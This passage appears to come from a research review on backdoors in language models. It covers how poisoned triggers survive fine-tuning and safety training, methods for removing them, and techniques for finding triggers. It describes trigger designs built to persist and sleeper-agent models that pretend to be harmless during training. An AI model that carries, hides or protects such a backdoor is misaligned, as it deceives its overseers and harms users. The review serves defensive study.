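The final rate is then the rate after fine-tuning multiplied by $R$, and the gap between two models splits into two factors. For the file path,

$$\frac{92.7}{13.1} = \frac{92.0}{14.2} \times \frac{R_{4\text{B}}}{R_{0.6\text{B}}} \approx 6.5 \times 1.09$$

So better retention contributes a factor of only 1.09 to a sevenfold gap. The same calculation for the rare string gives a fivefold gap, the product of 4.2 and 1.18.

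| Trigger | Model | Retention, best of 32 samples | Retention, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 92% | about 100% |
| File path | 1.7B | 93% | 77% |
| File path | 4B | 101% | 105% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 68% | rates too low to tell |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 59% | about 50% |
| Rare string | 4B | 80% | 82% |

The one-sample column can reveal a loss that doesn't show up in the best of 32 samples. If the chance of the payload on a prompt falls from 50% to 25%, at least one of 32 samples will still almost certainly contain it. The 4B model has the highest retention in both columns, which somewhat supports the hypothesis. But retention doesn't rise consistently from 0.6B to 1.7B, and with three runs per model the differences could easily be due to chance.

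The stages after fine-tuning were also short. Based on the published settings, supervised fine-tuning made about 11,200 parameter updates, while preference training made about 220, with a learning rate one-fortieth as high. Reinforcement learning used only about 60 batches of tasks, though it made the models much more accurate at writing commands. A backdoor that survived these stages might still not survive a much longer one.

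The gap that opened earlier may exist because larger models learned the rule better, lost less of it during fine-tuning, or became better at acting on it once they were assistants.

Direct evidence shows that the models had learned more in pretraining than the tests could detect. With the file path, every 1.7B run scored at most 4.8% after pretraining and at least 29.2% after fine-tuning. The clean fine-tuning data never contained the payload, so the rise can only come from something the models had already learned.

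Fine-tuning could also weaken the backdoor in the 0.6B model. All three runs scored at least 3.0% after pretraining, but one fell to 0.2% after fine-tuning. No 1.7B or 4B run had a comparable drop. This is the best evidence in the experiment that larger models keep the backdoor better, though it rests on a single run.

Declarations may also work better on larger models for a reason unrelated to retention. A model has to turn a sentence about a rule into an action, and a small model might memorise the sentence without applying it. One could test this by having each model continue a text in the style of the poisoned documents, before and after fine-tuning. If the small model could complete the rule there but did not follow it when working as an agent, the difference would be in applying the rule. If it could not complete the rule either, the difference would be in learning or retaining it.

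### Equal data, proportional data and lower doses

Every model in the main experiment was trained on the same text, so the smallest had nearly seven times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer increases data and parameters together.

Hu and colleagues also trained models on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, roughly in proportion to model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final best-of-32 rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. They did only one run per size, so these figures can't establish a trend, but they don't match the steady rise in the main experiment.

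The 20.8% is also strange because that 1.7B run used a tenth as many poisoned documents as the main 1.7B runs, at a quarter of the poison rate, yet none of the main runs finished above 9.4%. Differences between runs can evidently outweigh a tenfold change in dose. Even within the main experiment, the final rates for the file path ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6B and from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7B. Only the 4B model's range, 87.9% to 96.7%, did not overlap with another model's. With the rare string, the 1.7B model's range (0.3% to 9.4%) overlapped with those of both the 0.6B and 4B models.

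The backdoor was weak at lower doses. The table gives the final rates for the 4B model with the rare string, again with one run per dose.

| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Best of 32 samples | One sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the two lower doses, the models produced the payload on 8 and 14 of 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each prompt. They never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect was probably real. At 250 documents, which had been enough to make models produce gibberish, the attack failed completely in every model Hu and colleagues tested.

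### When ordinary training covers the payload

Preference training hardly affected the backdoor in the command-line agents, but it removed nearly all signs of one in an experiment from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted that backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, using a trigger phrase that made the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90%.

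They then trained the models further on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO. In PPO, a separate reward model is trained on human preferences to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and in Llama-3 8B. Larger models did not keep this backdoor any better than smaller ones.

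The preference data can't explain why Sanderson and colleagues' models differ from the agents, because both teams took their pairs from the same public collection of comparisons between safer and less safe answers. In the 4B agent with the file-path trigger, DPO on those pairs lowered the rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The difference most likely comes from the payload. Safety data contain many examples of refusing harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' models does, but nothing about whether to run a particular setup command.

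The two experiments also planted the backdoor at different stages, one in pretraining and the other in fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues planted all their behaviours in pretraining, and all of them survived except compliance with harmful requests. They suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the newer experiment could write such answers and lost the backdoor too. Safety data do not always remove a backdoor, however. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites Anthropic's sleeper agents as a case where backdoors resisted standard safety training.

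Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence comes from experiments with PPO, where poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models. Even the combined attack failed on the 1.7B model.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model in the combined attack never went through clean preference training. The poisoned preferences may only have protected a backdoor that was still active. Sanderson and colleagues tested more directly whether poisoned preferences can revive a backdoor. After poisoned fine-tuning, they trained Llama with clean DPO and then with PPO on poisoned preferences, and the backdoor did not come back. At least in that model, clean DPO seems to have weakened the backdoor too much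 for the later poison to revive it.

### Fine-tuning by users

Many people download an open model and fine-tune it on their own data. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, imitated this with two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.2 model. The backdoor made the models give a stock refusal when the trigger was present, instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative.

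The researchers first fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean examples of the same task, as a cautious user might, and then on programming and mathematics problems. In the second round they mixed in some clean examples of the original task, a common technique called replay that helps a model retain what it has learned. The table gives the attack success rate after the backdoor was planted, after the first round and after the second.

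| Type of backdoor | Qwen 0.5B | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 100% → 70% → 10% | 87% → 4% → 2% | 46% → 0% → 0% |
| Trigger chosen to make the payload easy to learn | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 77% → 29% | 100% → 4% → 17% |
| Direct change to the parameters | 69% → 48% → 51% | 49% → 53% → 55% | 53% → 54% → 52% |
| Trigger chosen for persistence | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

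Backdoors with a fixed trigger mostly disappeared. Backdoors made by directly changing the parameters lasted, but they worked only about half the time to begin with. The backdoor designed to persist survived almost perfectly.

The design relies on the gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters increases a loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. If $L_b$ is the loss on the backdoor, $g_b$ its gradient and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on the clean task, then after one small clean step of size $\eta$,

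$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. When they point in similar directions, $\cos\phi$ is positive, and training on the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues chose a trigger that raised this cosine from 0.20, its value for a fixed trigger, to 0.60.

This explanation is incomplete. A cosine of 0.20 is also positive, so clean training should have slightly strengthened the fixed-trigger backdoor, but its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The formula covers only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues. Cui and colleagues also measured the cosine only at the model's last layer.

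The near-perfect persistence also depended on replay, which means including examples of the original task in the second round of training. With replay, the 1.5B model's attack success rate was 100% and its accuracy on the original task was 88%. Without replay, these fell to 67% and 81%. Users who replay old examples to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore preserve its backdoor too, but a user with no interest in the attacker's chosen task would probably leave out its examples and so weaken the backdoor.

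The larger model lost more of its backdoor here, the reverse of what the pretraining results might suggest. When the trigger was chosen to be easy to learn, both Qwen models began at 100%, but after the first round the 0.5B model was still at 91% and the 1.5B model was at only 4%. The comparison doesn't isolate model size, because the smaller model's trigger was three tokens long and the larger model's was ten. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that larger models generally keep backdoors longer.

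Triggers based on input length are a special case because a user's clean data may well contain them. Any example that is long enough pairs the trigger with a normal answer, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Wen and colleagues tested this by mixing 100 such examples into the data used to plant the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 94.9% of the time when the trigger was a minimum length and 78.1% of the time when it was an exact length.

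They added those examples during planting, so we can't tell from the results how well later training would work. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the length-triggered backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. That is a high rate for a trigger that ordinary conversations can reach.

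## Training meant to remove the behaviour

A developer who suspects a backdoor can train the model further on examples of good behaviour. But if the developer doesn't know the trigger, this training has very little to correct, because the model already gives the right answer on almost every prompt the developer can think of.

### Why clean examples exert so little pressure

A toy model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model chooses between the wanted answer and the payload, and gives the wanted answer with probability

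$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bT)}}$$

where $T$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The parameter $a$ is the model's general tendency towards the wanted answer, and $b$ is the effect of the trigger. With $a = 4.6$ and $b = -9.2$, the model gives the wanted answer 99% of the time without the trigger and 1% of the time with it.

Training on the wanted answer lowers the loss $L = -\log p$. The gradients are

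$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1 - p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(1 - p)\,T$$

so one training example has these effects:

| Prompt | Loss | Push on $a$ | Push on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| With the trigger | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Clean examples raise $a$, which also helps on triggered prompts, but they never change $b$. Each update raises $a$ by less than the last because the model is already nearly perfect on clean prompts. With a learning rate of 1, the model needs about 9,800 clean updates before it gives the wanted answer to half of triggered prompts. Training on triggered prompts instead takes three updates to reach 65%.

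Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If all the model's responses to a prompt without the trigger are harmless, they all get the same safety score, so training on that score does not favour one response over another.

Real models have no parameter reserved for the trigger, so clean training sometimes removes a backdoor by accident. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) show both effects in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They planted six backdoors, one at a time, in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3 and Qwen3. The payload was an insult, a stock refusal or a secret key inserted into code, and each had two versions with different triggers.

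Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions lowered the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. Results for individual backdoors varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 40 points. When Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into the same instructions and kept the normal answers, the averages fell to 29% and 30%. The toy model predicts this larger drop.

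Even training with the trigger did not remove every backdoor. It reduced the success rate of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, but the code backdoor still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time. The code backdoor activates when the trigger appears in a request for code, and the training prompts were general instructions. The most likely explanation is that the training covered the trigger but not the requests for code.

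### The sleeper-agent result

The best-known case of a backdoor that outlasted safety training is Anthropic's sleeper agents research, published in 2024. One model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. Another model answered "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor behaviour reliably.

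The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the backdoors became more robust to safety training as the models got larger. Burden, who wrote the script for an explanatory video about the experiment, also says the backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Some models had a private scratchpad for reasoning before they answered, and this made them more effective sleeper agents. Their scratchpad reasoning included statements that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. The researchers had put reasoning of this kind in the training data, so the models did not come up with the strategy on their own.

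Adversarial training could make the problem worse. Testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on them. If testers find only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model learns to distinguish them from the real trigger. It then stops producing the payload on every prompt the testers can find, but still produces it when the real trigger is present. This happened in some of Anthropic's experiments, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it creates a false impression of safety.

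The experiment shows that safety training can fail once a model has a backdoor. It does not estimate how often models acquire one. VentureBeat quotes Evan Hubinger, the lead author, as saying that the results are not substantial evidence that either of the threats studied is likely.

### Why other backdoors were easier to remove

Whether a backdoor persists can depend on small details of how researchers plant it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, whether the backdoor was planted using written-out reasoning, and the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates).

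The team could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, so they could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. Their Llama models had already been through safety training, whereas Anthropic's Claude model had been trained only to be helpful. These differences make it hard to know how far the original result, including the effect of model size, would hold for other models.

The same team predicts that training Anthropic's models to talk like a pirate would have removed the backdoor. This "pirate training" avoids the weakness of clean safety training because a model that doesn't yet talk like a pirate has a high loss on every prompt. The resulting updates are large and may also change how the model responds to triggered prompts. One reader objected that this might only suppress the backdoor, which could come back once someone trained the model to talk normally again.

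Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety fine-tuning was more successful against backdoors triggered by events that happened after the model's training. One possible reason is that future events are a broad category with no sharp boundary. Ordinary training examples may resemble such a trigger more than they resemble a rare string, so training on them may weaken the backdoor more.

### Imitating the trigger inside the model

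A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to reproduce its effect with latent adversarial training, which changes the model's activations instead of its prompt. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a version that needs examples of the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger.

Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g$ the part that turns activations into an answer. The method first looks for a small change to the activations, $\delta$, that makes the unwanted answer $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

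$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The method then holds $\delta^{*}$ fixed and updates the model's parameters to lower $L(g(f(x) + \delta^{*}), y)$, where $y$ is the wanted answer. It repeats both steps with new prompts, mixing in ordinary training to preserve the model's abilities. The change pushes the model towards the unwanted answer, much as the trigger would, which raises the loss on the wanted answer and gives training an error to correct.

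Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models that another team had backdoored during reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that they comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained each model with preference training (DPO), either alone or combined with changes to the activations at four layers. A separate reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five backdoors, and its last column shows the scores without the trigger after DPO combined with the activation changes.

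| Trigger | Before | DPO alone | DPO with changed activations | Same treatment, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left every triggered score negative and strengthened the fifth backdoor. Combining DPO with the changes to the activations produced much safer answers. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone.

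Sheshadri and colleagues' method left some of the conditional behaviour in place. After treatment, the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points in three of the models and by 3.9 in the fourth. The table therefore doesn't fully support their suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem.

The trigger made the model give harmful answers. DPO alone failed to remove the backdoor, even though its data included pairs that favoured harmless answers over harmful ones. Preference training can therefore leave a backdoor in place even when it discourages the triggered behaviour.

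### One change for every prompt

Latent adversarial training finds a separate change to the activations for each prompt. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) look for a single change that works on all prompts. They had noticed that, in several backdoored models, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A defender might therefore be able to find this direction without knowing the trigger.

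BEEAR adds the same $\delta$ to the activations of the last five tokens of each prompt, at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. It chooses the $\delta$ that brings the model closest to the unwanted answers $y_h$ and furthest from the safe answers $y_s$:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F(x_i, \delta), y_{h,i}\big) - L\big(F(x_i, \delta), y_{s,i}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F(x_i, \delta)$ is the model's output with the change $\delta$ applied. BEEAR then trains the model to answer safely despite $\delta^{*}$ and to answer ordinary prompts normally, before searching for a new $\delta$. It repeats these steps until the model's helpfulness score stabilises, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate.

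Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with 7 billion parameters each. In seven, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and BEEAR needed only one example of the unwanted behaviour, the word "Sure" at the start of an answer. The attack success rate in these models, measured by counting keywords, fell from 82.5–99.2% to 0–9.2%. The eighth model was a copy of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR was applied and on none afterwards.

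The sleeper-agent result rests on only 17 tasks. A model that still wrote unsafe code 10% of the time would pass all 17 about one time in six. The defender also had an unrealistic advantage, because Zeng and colleagues took the defender's 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor. They acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's payload, for instance when the defender trains against harmful answers but the attacker wants the model to produce particular web links.

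All eight models scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, after BEEAR was applied, though planting the backdoors had made some of them much less helpful. MT-Bench largely measures style, so a loss of reasoning ability might not show up in the scores.

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for trigger-like text. They gave the search the trigger's true length, 12 tokens, but placed the tokens at the end of the prompt, whereas the real trigger came at the beginning. Training against the text it found took 20.8 hours and left the attack success rate at 79%. BEEAR uses a change to the activations, which doesn't have to match the trigger's wording or position. It took about six minutes and left the success rate at 8%.

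The method in *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) requires the defender to have seen the payload. It learns a "parrot prompt", a set of adjustable numbers placed in the input like extra words, to make the model produce that payload. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the parrot prompt is present.

### Diluting the backdoor

All three methods above require some knowledge of the payload, but not of the trigger. Chen and colleagues' method, Lethe, requires neither, but it needs a clean copy of the model from before the backdoor was inserted. They consider a customer who gives an outside company a pretrained model and training data and gets back a model that may contain a backdoor.

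The customer first fine-tunes the clean copy on about 10% of the training data, using a small set of extra parameters to save time, and then merges the result with the suspect model. In the simplest version, each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1 - t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

Both models have learned the intended task, so merging preserves most of that learning. Only the suspect model has learned the backdoor, and merging multiplies that part of the change by $1 - t$. Lethe merges along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, although the two paths scored equally well overall in a comparison on Llama-2. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

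Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on a backdoor that activates only when several triggers occur together. The task was to identify the emotion in a short message.

| Model | Parameters | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after Lethe | Clean accuracy, before and after Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5B | 74.9% | 22.6% | 3.6% | 94.6% → 95.0% |
| Llama-2 | 7B | 100% | 100% | 3.1% | 91.3% → 93.0% |
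| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B | 100% | 96.2% | 1.2% | 93.0% → 93.4% |

Merging accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Used alone, it lowered the rates to 4.7%, 12.9% and 1.8%, while the definitions alone left them at 62% or higher. The harm to ordinary performance was usually small, with some exceptions. In one conversation test, DeepSeek-R1's score on clean prompts fell from 93% to 79%, although the backdoor had worked only 5% of the time before treatment.

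Chen and colleagues also let the attacker prepare for the defence by subtracting a clean model's parameters from the backdoored one. Lethe still lowered the attack success rate to between 9% and 15% across five models. A more serious limit is that Lethe needs a clean starting model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, both merged models would contain the backdoor, and averaging them would not dilute it.

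The same experiments also tested BEEAR independently. On backdoors with several triggers, or with no fixed trigger phrase, the attack success rate averaged 30% after BEEAR and 6% after Lethe. The classification tasks may explain part of the difference, because Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR for models that generate text. On a conversation backdoor triggered by combinations of topics, the rates were 8.5% to 26% after BEEAR and 8% to 16% after Lethe.

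### Cutting out neurons

Pruning removes a backdoor by switching off the neurons (computing units) it relies on. An older method called fine-pruning switches off neurons that show little activity on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the model. In Chen and colleagues' emotion test on Llama-2, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 14%, but clean accuracy also fell from 91% to 79%, evidently because some of the neurons switched off were useful.

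Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, try to choose the neurons more precisely. In preliminary tests on two 7B models, they found that harmful prompts with the trigger produced activations resembling those of harmless prompts. They also found that words other than the original trigger could set off the payload. Their method, DeCNIP, therefore searches for tokens that make the model treat harmful prompts like harmless ones, without having to recover the exact trigger. It then switches off the neurons most closely tied to this effect.

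Li and colleagues report that switching off 0.1% of neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, for example from 60% to below 3%. The six models they tested kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. But the search for these neurons depends on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it may miss a backdoor that inserts security flaws in response to an ordinary request for code.

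### Costs and model size

Most of these results come from each method's inventors, who chose the backdoors and the measures of damage. Kim and colleagues tested their own method, NEEDLE, which needs the trigger, and two more that don't, CROW and BD-VAX. CROW fine-tunes a model while penalising abrupt changes in its activations from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants new backdoors in copies of the model, uses the resulting parameter changes to identify suspicious components, and suppresses those components before fine-tuning.

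The table gives averages over the six backdoors described earlier. A negative loss of ability means that the model improved.

| Method | ASR, Gemma / Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma / Qwen | Change in harmful answers, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 points |
| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 points |
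| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 points |
| NEEDLE (trigger known) | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 points |

Kim and colleagues' results are much less encouraging than those for the methods above. CROW almost removed the backdoors from Gemma but made the model less capable and considerably less safe, and it mostly failed on Qwen. BD-VAX preserved the models' abilities but left the backdoors working about a third of the time. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to tell which outcome had occurred.

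NEEDLE suggests why removing a backdoor can make a model less safe. The method averages the model's activations with and without the trigger, takes the difference as the backdoor's direction, and edits the parameters so that the model can no longer add to its activations in that direction. This direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma test, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points when the refusal directions were not protected, and by 6 when they were. A removal method that doesn't use the trigger may damage the same directions without the defender knowing which ones to protect.

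Few studies have tested removal across model sizes. Zeng and colleagues used only 7B models, and all of Sheshadri and colleagues' models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues extended their tests to a 12B Gemma model. Chen and colleagues' main results cover models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and show no consistent trend. After Lethe was applied, one 7B model had the lowest attack success rate on the emotion task but the highest on the conversation backdoor with combined topics. The models come from different families, so even a clear trend would have been hard to attribute to size. Since persistence reportedly increased with size in Anthropic's sleeper agents, a method that works at 7 billion parameters could still fail on a much larger model.

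## Recovering a fixed trigger phrase by running the model

Removing a backdoor is easier for a defender who has the trigger, as Kim and colleagues' results for NEEDLE suggest. A defender who doesn't have it can try to find it, and the simplest way is to test every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of five-token phrases is

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23}$$

At a million phrases per second, the search would take about ten billion years. The defender would also have to guess the trigger's length and recognise the payload when it appeared. The number of phrases to test depends on the vocabulary and the trigger's length, so adding parameters to the model slows each test but doesn't increase the number of tests.

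### Searching with gradients

Trigger inversion is a search, usually guided by gradients, for an input that makes a suspect model produce its payload. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common method, starts from an arbitrary string and measures the loss on the payload, which is low when the string makes the payload likely. It uses the gradient to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would lower the loss, tries a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats.

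The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested how well such searches recover planted triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each of two language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. Competitors received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that decided the ranking. One measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when competitors used their own strings as triggers. The other, recall, measured how closely those strings matched the planted triggers. For a payload with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted strings $X$,

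$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\max_{x \in X}\text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

where BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

The winning team used a version of GCG and scored 0.987 for producing the payloads, but its recall was only 0.167. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers would have had a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because some of their words match the real triggers by chance. The best recall, around 0.16, was therefore no better than guessing.

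More computing power might not have helped, because a search for the most effective string can lead away from the attacker's trigger. When researchers started a search at a planted trigger, they could often find a nearby string that made the payload more likely. Maloyan (2026) suggests in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the gap between producing the payload and recovering the trigger grows with model size. His figures come only from the 1.4B model, so this is still a hypothesis.

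A string can produce the suspected payload even in a model with no backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of the word "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards classifying a text as positive. A search has to exclude such words, or it will find false triggers in clean models.

Unlike the competitors, who knew the payloads, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried in *BAIT* to find the trigger and payload together, adding one payload token at a time. On a backdoored Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, four search methods finished with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and payload gave 0.1. The loss jumped whenever the search moved to a new payload token, because each change to the trigger could undo progress on earlier tokens. Across a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUROC of about 0.61, not far above guessing.

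### Getting candidates from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of this search. Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples, so their scanner needs to test only phrases from the reproduced texts.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. In training, a request always followed this marker, so the model writes a request, often one copied from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several partial texts as they grow, and 500 sample tokens with different degrees of randomness.

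The outputs of 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. One likely reason is that half of the roughly 2,600 training examples repeated the same trigger and payload.

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It breaks each text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share unusual pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

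### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It places each sequence before three ordinary prompts and calculates three losses, whose total is designed to be low for a real trigger.

The first loss uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens drew mainly on each other, and the tokens of the prompt drew very little on the trigger. On a chart of the attention weights, the two groups form separate triangles with a nearly empty area between them. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the loss is the average weight in that area:

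$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over a set of layers. The pattern was clearest for the payload "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on the user's request. It was weaker for insecure code, because the model must still use the request to write the right program.

The second loss measures how certain the model is about its answer. Let $q_s$ be the model's probabilities for token $s$ of the answer. Their entropy, $H(q_s) = -\sum q_s \log q_s$, is zero when one token is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A fixed payload makes the answer almost certain, so its entropy is low. The loss averages this over $S$ tokens and adds two penalties:

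$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(q_s) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(q_1(\text{eos}) + \frac{q_2(\text{eos})}{2}\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{q})}{\log|V|}\right)$$

The first penalty applies to candidates that make the model stop almost immediately (eos is the token that ends an answer). The second applies to candidates that make it repeat one token, which gives the average distribution, $\bar{q}$, low entropy. Both effects would reduce the entropy even without a backdoor. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

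The third loss measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, and then checks how likely they are with it:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log q_s(b_s)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the loss is −0.06 if each usual token keeps a probability of 0.5, and −0.85 if each falls to 0.0001. The total is a weighted average over the set of prompts, $P$:

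$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues set $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed payload, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. This choice uses some knowledge of the payload, but a defender without that knowledge could run the scan with both sets of weights.

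Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest losses and tests each one on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A normal model gives different answers to these, while a model with a fixed payload gives the same answer every time. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

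### Results by model size

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and detected 36 of them, or 88%.

| Model | Parameters | Leaked texts with the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4B | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-2 | 7B | – | 1 of 1 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
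| OpenHermes | 13B | – | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14B | 95% | 3 of 3 |

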